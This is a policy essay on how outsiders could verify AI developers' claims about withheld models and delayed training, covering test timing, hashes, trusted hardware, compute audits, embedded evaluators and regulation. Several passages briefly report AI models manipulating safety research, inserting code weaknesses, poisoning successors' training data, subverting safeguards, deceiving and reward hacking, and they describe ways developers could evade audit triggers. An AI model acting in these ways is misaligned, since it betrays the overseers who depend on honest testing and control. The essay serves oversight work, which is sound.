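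Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised in 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases that were more powerful than existing models. At an international summit in 2024, Google had also promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. The parliamentarians called the delay a "failure to honour" the summit promise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish its safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested.

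Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models undergo rigorous checks "including by U.K. AISI". It then told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, so the letter's request for dates was a good one. Google can also point out that the phrase "publicly report" contains no deadline. But anyone could use the model from the day of its release, so AISI had no chance to find faults before the public had access.

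Google has since become more cautious and publishes far more. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it released the model first to only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and volunteered early access to the US government, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages by Nolan's count and eight by TIME's. The new model's card has 14 pages and its separate safety report has 217, according to thezvi's review of *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for several kinds of danger.

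It is harder to say whether Google now publishes on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the date each card was last updated, which for Argon is 13 October, so it doesn't show whether a card was available on launch day. It has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only". Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", so the company still largely decides when to involve them.

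### Before release or before internal use?

The Frontier Model Forum thinks developers should be able to choose when outside assessors test a system. It says they may engage assessors at the times "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. The best argument for this is that few organisations can do the work. If a thorough assessment takes a team four weeks, the team can complete about 13 a year, and each assessment of a checkpoint that the developer later discards leaves one fewer for models that people will use. Readers may also mistakenly apply a premature result to the finished product. The Forum does want some outside work to begin early. It considers reviews of a developer's test methods most valuable while the developer can still change them. A developer that follows this advice can't use an unfinished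 model as a reason to hide its test plans.

METR and others object that the danger begins when a company's own staff start using a model. Charnock and colleagues write that a faulty or compromised model inside a developer could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code, or poison the training data of its successor. Thieves could also steal it. If staff use a model for ten weeks before release and outsiders test it in the last two, the outsiders arrive after eight weeks of risk, and by then the model may have helped to build the next one. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development. The breaches that led to the July halt did not require a public release either, since one of the three models responsible was an internal research model.

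The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Testing a checkpoint that will be gone next month is of little use to a customer who wants to know whether the finished product is safe, but very useful to someone who wants to know whether the model is dangerous today. The Forum's position is therefore strongest for models that nobody is using yet. Once engineers rely on a model for their daily work, the developer can't reasonably say that it is too unstable to test. But the July breaches occurred during testing, so earlier access also means securing the test environment earlier.

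### Taking the timing out of the developer's hands

Amodei proposes giving embedded evaluators ongoing access to training as well as to finished models, so the developer would have no scheduled test to postpone. For outside testers, a rule could set when testing happens, if the developer agreed to the rule or the law required it.

Testers could be given access when training has used a set amount of computation. Developers already track this amount because computation is so expensive, and testers could start before anyone uses the model. Suppose they get access at 10 units of computation and again each time the total doubles. If pretraining takes 10 units and post-training takes one more, testers arrive at the end of pretraining but miss post-training, because the model never reaches the 20 units required for their next visit. A developer could also avoid the trigger by stopping a run at 9.9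 units, or by training a small model on a large one's answers and counting only the small model's computation. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can also become much more capable by using more computation while answering, which a threshold on training computation wouldn't capture.

Access could instead begin within a week of first internal use. This would answer METR's objection most directly, but it would give the developer a reason to call the first months of use a "trial", much as Google called a public release experimental. The parliamentarians' definition of deployment would not help, because it applies only once the public has access. Charnock and colleagues offer a better starting point. They count a model as internally deployed once it does work that materially shapes the company's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training data or maintaining core systems.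 A model could therefore trigger access even if it ran automatically, without any employee typing questions into it. The developer could still trigger access with a weak checkpoint and replace it with a much stronger one after the testers had left.

A fixed interval between visits avoids arguments about definitions, but if testers came every 90 days, a developer could start using a new model the day after they left and have almost three months before they returned, or withdraw a version it didn't want tested just before they came. Random visits would make both tactics riskier. If testers had a one in 90 chance of arriving on any given day, they would come about four times a year on average, and would have a 28% chance of arriving at least once while a model was in use if staff used it for 30 days. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report test scores at every major update of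 an internal model or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. The same rule could determine when testers get access, but the developer would be tempted to describe major updates as minor.

None of these triggers addresses the complaint that the model is still changing. To address it, the developer could give testers an early checkpoint, say six weeks before the planned release, and later a list of everything it had changed since. The testers would do their long assessment on the checkpoint, then spend two or three days on the final version, repeating the tests the changes were most likely to affect and a random selection of the others.

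The short retest is necessary because results can change between checkpoints, as they may have for Mythos Preview, but it will catch only large changes. Suppose 1% of attacks got past the early version's safeguards, and the testers try 100 attacks on the final version and report an increase if four or more succeed. If the true rate is still 1%, they will wrongly report an increase less than 2% of the time. If it has risen to 5%, they will detect the increase about 74% of the time, but only about 14% of the time if it has doubled to 2%.

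A developer could exploit this by leaving a change off the list, or by saving its most important training for the weeks after the long assessment. Running the same sample of tests on both versions would help reveal an omitted change, since a large difference that nothing on the list explains suggests that something is missing. To address late training, the rule could require a new full assessment if all the training since the last one exceeded, say, 5% of the computation used before that assessment. If the limit applied to each round of training separately, a developer could add 4% five times without reaching it.

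## Can records, hardware and cryptography prove that work was held back?

Rules about when outsiders may test a system depend on the developer's records. Testers need to know that the file they received is the checkpoint they asked for, and that training stopped where the log ends. Computer scientists can prove some of this without the developer revealing its secrets. It is easy to prove which version of a file or plan existed on a given date, but harder to prove that a test ran. A developer can prove that a training run did not happen only by accounting for everything its computers did.

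### Fixing a file or a plan in place

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A widely used method called SHA-256 computes one as follows:

1. The program reads the file as a long string of ones and zeros, pads the end, and cuts the string into blocks of 512 bits.
2. It takes a fixed starting value of 256 bits and mixes the first block into it, in 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining.
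3. It mixes the second block into the result, then the third, and so on to the end of the file.
4. The final 256 bits are the hash, usually written as 64 characters.

The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, it begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to build a second file with the same hash. Matching a given hash by trying files at random would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts.

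A developer could publish the hashes of all the classifiers it has saved without revealing anything useful about them. When a laboratory picks one to test, it computes the hash of the file it receives and compares it with the published hash for that classifier. If they match, the developer has sent the right file.

If the hashes don't match, the laboratory learns only that the files differ, and the difference could be one harmless number or the whole model. A system's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on the score at which a classifier raises a flag, so the developer has to hash those settings too. Customers can't use this check because the model runs on the developer's servers and they never have the file.

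A hash also doesn't show how a model was made. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, points out that no independent party can recompute a trained model and look for a mismatch. Outsiders have to trust whoever signed the training record, and the paper warns that an attacker who compromises the signer can produce a valid record for a corrupted run.

A developer can also use a hash to commit to a schedule without revealing it yet. It adds a long random number to the text of the schedule, hashes the two together, and publishes the hash at once, perhaps in a newspaper or a regulatory filing. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the text. If the text were just "Pretraining starts on 16 November 2026", an outsider could hash the same sentence with every date in the year and find the match in less than a second. The developer later reveals the text and the number,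 and anyone can then confirm that it had written the text by the day it published the hash.

A dishonest developer could seal ten schedules and open only the one that suited it. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only one schedule for each training run, but the developer could still seal a start date it never meant to keep and later announce an impressive delay. *Position* (2026), a paper on standard formats for AI records, separates the integrity of a record, which cryptography can guarantee, from its truthfulness, which an outsider has to establish. Sealing still helps, because the developer can't rewrite the schedule once purchase orders or former employees contradict it.

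### Proving that a test ran

A laboratory may not want to show its test to the developer, and the developer may not want to hand over its classifier. They can still run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory. Even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter that memory.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's hash. When the program finishes, the chip uses the key to sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program ran and what it produced. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge a signature.

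*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a laboratory and a developer that distrust each other could test the developer's classifier on the laboratory's conversations. Both read the testing program in advance. The laboratory then supplies the conversations and the developer the classifier, both encrypted so that only the approved program can open them. Because the developer might fear that the test would copy its classifier, the program releases very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software.

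A developer could use an attestation to prove that it had finished a test, while keeping the score sealed until it had repaired the fault. But it could also run twenty tests and present only one. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could keep a secure count of the statements they sign, so an inspector would notice if any were missing. No AI chip does this for all its work today.

The hardware has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

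These weaknesses matter less for a not-ready claim than for a treaty between hostile states. A developer that wanted a failing score would have little need to break into its own chips, because it could submit a bad classifier and get a genuine attestation that the classifier failed.

A zero-knowledge proof does the same job with mathematics, so nobody has to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It then runs the model and writes every step of the calculation as equations. In many of these systems, the equations all hold only if two very long polynomials are identical. If the developer has cheated, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. The checker picks one point at random from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, so the chance that two different polynomials agree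 there is less than one in two trillion. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the weights.

The checker learns only that the committed model gave this output for this input. But the developer has to do a lot of extra computing. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the results reported for proof systems built for transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, all show that non-linear steps take 100 to 200 times as much computation to verify as linear ones. Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is linear, so this ratio doesn't apply to proving a whole answer.

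The organisers of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* list how to scale such proofs to modern AI work as an open research question. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which Google helped to fund, aims for proofs that need less computation. A misuse classifier may be much smaller than the model it guards, so a developer could probably prove the classifier's score well before it could prove the results of a long test on a frontier model.

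Narrower proofs are already practical. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a system that proves, with only a modest delay, that a particular open-source safeguard ran before an AI agent answered. According to the paper, developers should not advertise this as proof of safety, because a safeguard can run every time and still miss an attack.

### Why a missing training run is harder to prove

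A developer can prove that it trained a model by producing the model. To prove that it did not train one, it has to show that its chips were used for other work and that it had no other chips. Not having a model to show isn't enough, because one could be stored on a disk somewhere.

According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector has to confirm four things: that the developer's declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs complied with the rules, that the known chips did nothing else, and that no hidden chips exist. The developer needs to defeat only one of these checks, so its account is about as reliable as the weakest check.

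Consider a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Six weeks contain about 3.6 million seconds, and the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.6 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the developer can account for only 95% of the operations, the missing 5% comes to about 7 × 10²⁴. That is roughly 70% of the 10²⁵-operation threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

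Whether this gap matters depends on what the developer claims. Five percent of six weeks is about two days. If the developer says it has delayed a three-month run that needs all 100,000 chips, it could complete only about 2% of that run in the gap, and its claim would still be substantially true. If it says it has trained no new model of any kind, it could use the same gap to train a capable one undetected.

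An error about the chips' efficiency can hide much more computation. Suppose the developer declares enough work to fill six weeks at 40% of full speed, but its engineers have reached 50% without disclosing it. The chips would finish the declared work in 4.8 weeks. Even if every declared job was genuine, they could perform another 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the remaining 1.2 weeks, five times as many as in the first example.

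The inspector could guard against this by assuming that every developer reaches 50%. An honest developer that managed only 40% could then account for only four fifths of its chips' time, and would look guilty. Baker and colleagues note that real use varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the equipment. They suggest helping honest developers become more efficient, and comparing each job's power consumption with the expected pattern. But there is still no simple way to convert a chip's power reading into a number of operations.

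### Checking the declared work

An inspector can repeat samples of a training run that lasted months and can't be repeated in full. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, together with the code and data it used between them. The inspector picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one in each pair, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. An exact match is unlikely, because the same program can give slightly different numbers on different hardware.

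If a run has 10,000 such segments, repeating 100 takes 1% of the original computing. If 3% of the segments are false, the inspector has a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. But a developer could join the records of two genuine runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and 100 random checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. The inspector therefore also needs tests that take little computing and can be run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

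A developer hiding a training run would have more to gain by exaggerating its other work. It could claim to have run an experiment ten times when it ran it once and copied the answer, or declare a program full of unnecessary calculations that it never carried out. Inspectors could search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues consider the unnecessary calculations harder to deal with.

The developer won't let its code, weights and customers' conversations leave the building for these checks. Baker and colleagues propose a data centre that the developer and the inspector secure together, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes the same. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspector supplies and protects the chips, and the developer controls the exits and everything that leaves. The room may also need a metal shield to block radio signals.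 Nobody has built a data centre like this for AI.

### Looking for undeclared chips

Even an accurate account of 100,000 chips can't prove that work was held back if the developer has another 50,000 somewhere else. Inspectors could use satellite images, including infrared ones that show heat, to look for undeclared data centres, but Baker and colleagues point out that a determined state might put one underground or under water.

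Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record them as they leave the factory, count them at each data centre and use cameras to check that they stay there. Tracking chips also works better when training is spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart say that a group of, for instance, 5,000 chips could take part in a larger run. That many chips is 5% of the 100,000 in the example.

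A private company would find it harder than a state to hide training. It has to buy or rent its chips from somebody, and auditors can compare its payments with the sites it has declared. They would also have to check its partners' payments, since a partner could do the training.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to rule out a large training run without tracking each job. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips that answer customers' questions send out only text. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still serve customers, but they could no longer train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would examine the equipment without needing to see any code. For a developer that has promised to put off pretraining, this may be the most practical check,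 although it would also interrupt any research or post-training that needs more than one group.

### What exists today?

| Method | How far it has come | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signed records | In everyday use | A developer willing to publish them in time |
| Trusted hardware for tests | On sale, and in use in pilots | Better protection against an owner who tampers with it |
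| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research systems | Affordable proofs for large models |
| Records of every job, signed by the chips | A limited version exists | A way to show that no record is missing |
| Repeating samples of training | Limited experiments | A jointly secured data centre, and defences against fake code |
| Power meters | The meters exist | A reliable way to turn readings into operations |
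| Devices that sample traffic between chips | A proposal | Suitable devices and a way to analyse the data |
| Restricted connections between chips | A proposal that mostly uses existing equipment | A trial |
| Inspections and chip counts | Possible now | Permission to enter |

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres today, but that inspectors could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of development, though physical access can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical methods until much more research is done, and they consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the closest to ready.

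The agreement among these three sources is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because they share contributors. Scher co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker and colleagues'. All three also address the case of a powerful state determined to cheat. A government checking a company on its own territory can send in inspectors and question staff under oath, so it might get useful answers sooner. Scher and Thiergart list domestic regulation, where opponents are less capable, among the subjects that still need study.

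### What could Anthropic prove about its delay?

A published hash, the easiest of these proofs to produce, would have been the most useful for checking the delay of pretraining from November to January. If Anthropic had published a hash of its training schedule in August, it could now release the schedule to show the original start date, and outsiders could work out how long the delay was. A November start date in that schedule would also count against the suggestion that Anthropic had always planned a gap between training runs.

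Anthropic can't produce this evidence afterwards, because a hash published in December proves only that the document existed by then. The best substitute would be a dated record that someone else already held, such as a cloud company's record of chips reserved for November. Anthropic can still seal its plan for January, including the conditions under which it would delay the run again.

Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can do little here because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. They could confirm an alignment score for Anthropic's current models, but someone has to try to break in to show that the company's security is too weak to protect its next model.

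Checking whether pretraining has secretly begun requires knowing what the chips are doing. If they were idle, the data centre's owner could show it with an electricity meter. But at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would waste about $200 million. A developer would much rather use them to serve customers and refine existing models, and it would then need records to show that the chips were not being used for pretraining.

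Anthropic would have to keep a list of every job from the first day, with the chips and time each one used. It would also need the checkpoints, code and data needed to repeat samples of the work, and meter readings taken by someone else. Each evening, it could hash the day's list together with the previous day's hash and send the new hash to a regulator. If it later removed one day's jobs, none of the hashes after that day would match those the regulator held. Records that Anthropic kept privately in November are much weaker evidence, but it could start sending hashes for the weeks that remain.

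Today, the data centre's owner or an embedded evaluator could probably use such records to rule out a full-scale run, because a job that occupies most of the chips for weeks is hard to disguise. But they couldn't rule out a smaller run. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, so somebody would also have to define which work counts as research and which as pretraining.

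A developer could evade a clear limit of 10²⁴ operations per job by dividing a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations into 150 jobs, each starting where the last one stopped. An inspector could look for this by comparing the hash of each job's starting weights with the hashes of earlier results. The developer could defeat this check by changing a single weight, so the inspector would have to compare the weights themselves, perhaps inside trusted hardware.

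Even a complete account would support only Anthropic's claim about what it did, not its claim about why. The chips' records would be the same whether the company was waiting for better security or for a convenient date.

### Can a true proof mislead?

Paris and colleagues think methods like these can undermine the accountability they are meant to provide. Before researchers can verify anything with cryptography or statistics, they have to turn a messy question about a company's behaviour into a precise one about a computation. Paris and colleagues argue that researchers rely on shared, unexamined assumptions to do this, and that the resulting fallacies leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead the public to trust a process that doesn't deserve it.

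A developer could prove that one data centre did no pretraining for six weeks, and newspapers might then report that it had proved its pause was genuine. The proof would be sound, but the developer would have chosen the data centre, the dates and the definition of pretraining, and could have trained the model elsewhere.

The people who develop these methods acknowledge that they have some limits. Baker and colleagues say that even a perfectly verified technical rule needs a separate analysis to show that it serves its purpose. *Position* warns that records without outside verification could become "compliance theater". Paris and colleagues would keep verification, but they want to combine technical checks with other kinds and involve more disciplines in designing them.

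Even a narrow proof is useful, because the alternative is often no proof at all. In Chaudhury's audit, readers could directly verify only about a fifth of developers' public claims. A developer that can't prove its claim about one data centre will probably make the broad claim anyway. A sealed schedule or a signed log at least gives a journalist or a court something definite to compare with later evidence.

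The objection is therefore strongest when the developer decides what to prove, because it will choose claims it can prove, and much weaker when a regulator or critic decides. There is also a danger that a developer will offer a certificate in place of an inspection, and that officials who don't understand the mathematics may be glad to accept it. If the certificate covers only one data centre, officials should first ask for a list of the developer's other data centres.

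## Who may look inside the company, and what must they be shown?

Someone working inside a developer can ask for what a certificate leaves out, such as a list of the other data centres or the memo that set the original training date. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

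### The evaluators at Anthropic

The first team, made up of six METR employees, has begun work, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it will usually share this information when an important question depends on it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague.

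Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can object in public without revealing what it removed. Anthropic seems to have conceded some of these terms late. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

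Anthropic's other two evaluators started with less access than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Accenture's exact role was "still being worked out". CyberScoop wrote on 30 November that all three evaluators had "employee-like access". Either Anthropic had widened the other two evaluators' access since October, or CyberScoop applied METR's terms to all three.

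SecureBio's expertise is probably the most relevant to a misuse classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. But under its October terms, it couldn't tell the public that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were good enough unless Anthropic agreed.

### The assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
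| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees it may freely talk to |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
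| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the main job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task). Those are close to the faults that newspapers attributed to GPT-6.1 Astra. But the public can't use a shelved model, so under its limit on publishing, Transluce could study the tests that the model failed and still have to keep its results for that model private.

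*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to speak publicly about the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

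### Could they check the reason for a hold?

An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic could test the classifiers, compare the result with the internal standard, and see which employees were still using a restricted model. It could also follow the repairs from week to week. Checking the company's reason for holding the model back is harder because it requires evidence about how the company made that decision.

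The most useful evidence would be dates. If a company decided on 1 November to postpone a launch and its classifiers first failed a test on 10 November, the failure can't have been the original reason. An evaluator would also want to know whether the company had reserved enough chips to serve the model and what its sales staff had told customers. If the company had a launch date and the chips to meet it, and dropped the date only after the failed test, a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the delay.

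It isn't clear that METR can see all of this. Its access is modelled on that of the risk assessment teams, who may not need sales plans or chip budgets. The exclusion for legally privileged information could also limit what METR sees, because companies often consult lawyers about a delay that investors will hear about. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings covers risks, incidents and practices, so METR might have to argue that giving a false reason for a delay counts as a practice.

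Assessors at OpenAI would have an even harder time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the four assessors has access to the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show whether the official reason for a delay surprised engineers. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. That partly answers the objection, but an employee who doubts the official reason may not want the company to know that an assessor has asked to speak to her.

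### What METR found in Anthropic's private report

METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what private access can add. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators.

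METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

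The public sentence may have been accurate, but it made a close call look settled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later data did not settle the matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate of the growth in benchmark scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes values above and below a doubling, which is where Anthropic's policy sets its threshold.

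An evaluator could compare a not-ready claim with internal records. Suppose a company says publicly that its classifiers are "not yet at the standard", while an internal memo lists a score of 89% against a standard of 90%, with a fix expected by Friday. The public claim would be true, but a reader who knew what was in the memo would expect a very short delay.

METR also revealed that Anthropic had several unreleased models that finished training between July and October. This confirms that by November the company had finished models it could hold back. Because METR used codenames, outsiders can't tell whether any of these models is the one whose internal use Anthropic limited.

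The main weakness of METR's review is that the public can see little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR on much of what they previously had to trust Anthropic on, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent.

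### How independent are the evaluators?

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can do this work only while Anthropic continues to give it access.

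Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand their capacity for such evaluations. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a company that might be bought also has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

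Developers choose their own evaluators, which may be a bigger problem than payment. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not be invited back. METR's November review is some evidence against this concern, because METR concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, and published this two weeks before the company's shares began trading. But the finding may have pleased investors, since it meant Anthropic was improving its models faster than it had admitted. Publishing a finding that the company had invented a reason for a delay would be a harder test of an evaluator's independence.

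Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of assessment teams and the staff they may speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. The article also cites the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

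In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking a single claim that a system is not ready is a much smaller job. Six people could compare one classifier's scores with one written standard in a few days, provided that they, not the company, choose what to work on.

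Evaluators may also be biased toward accepting a not-ready claim. Many of them took the job because they worry about AI, so they will look hard for faults in a model that a company calls safe, but they may be less suspicious of a company that says it is waiting. It would help to include somebody who loses from the delay. Accenture helps businesses use AI and might like a better model soon, so its agreement that the classifiers fall short would be informative for the same reason as the converter makers' testimony to the EPA.

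### Which authorities could test the claim?

Embedded evaluators can work inside an AI developer only if it invites them. Amodei now wants Congress to require them. In the meantime, officials have various powers over AI developers, but most are weakest before a system is released.

The European Commission has the strongest powers to inspect AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer to a request for information. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate.

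These powers would be more than enough to check a classifier's score. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that has not supplied a model to anyone in Europe could therefore argue that the Commission has nothing to evaluate. That argument is weaker if selected European customers already have access. And if the classifiers that the developer calls unready also guard a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could examine them there.

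California's SB 53 covers unreleased models more directly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies whether a statement overstates safety or danger. A company that falsely claimed a fault in its defences against biological weapons could therefore break the law, although the fine would be small.

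Still, California receives a summary, not the model. The state would have to suspect a violation and investigate before it learned much more. It is willing to go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state's lawyers can demand internal documents through a lawsuit, but a lawsuit would probably take far longer than a six-week delay.

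New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for claims made in 2026. Large developers will then have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department has examined banks for decades, so it may know how to question a company from the inside, but the Act relies on documents and reports rather than on officials testing models. The Act and Illinois's SB 315 also both raise the question of when a developer's duties begin. A duty that begins only when a developer releases a model, even a duty to submit to an audit, doesn't help outsiders check a model that the developer is holding back.

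In the September White House accord, six technology companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to make a company test a model or answer a question. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its four assessments, which suggests that a company can consider its pledge fulfilled without letting anyone check why it has held back a model.

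### Models that never leave the building

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes three ways a model used only inside a company can escape oversight under the American and European rules of 2025.

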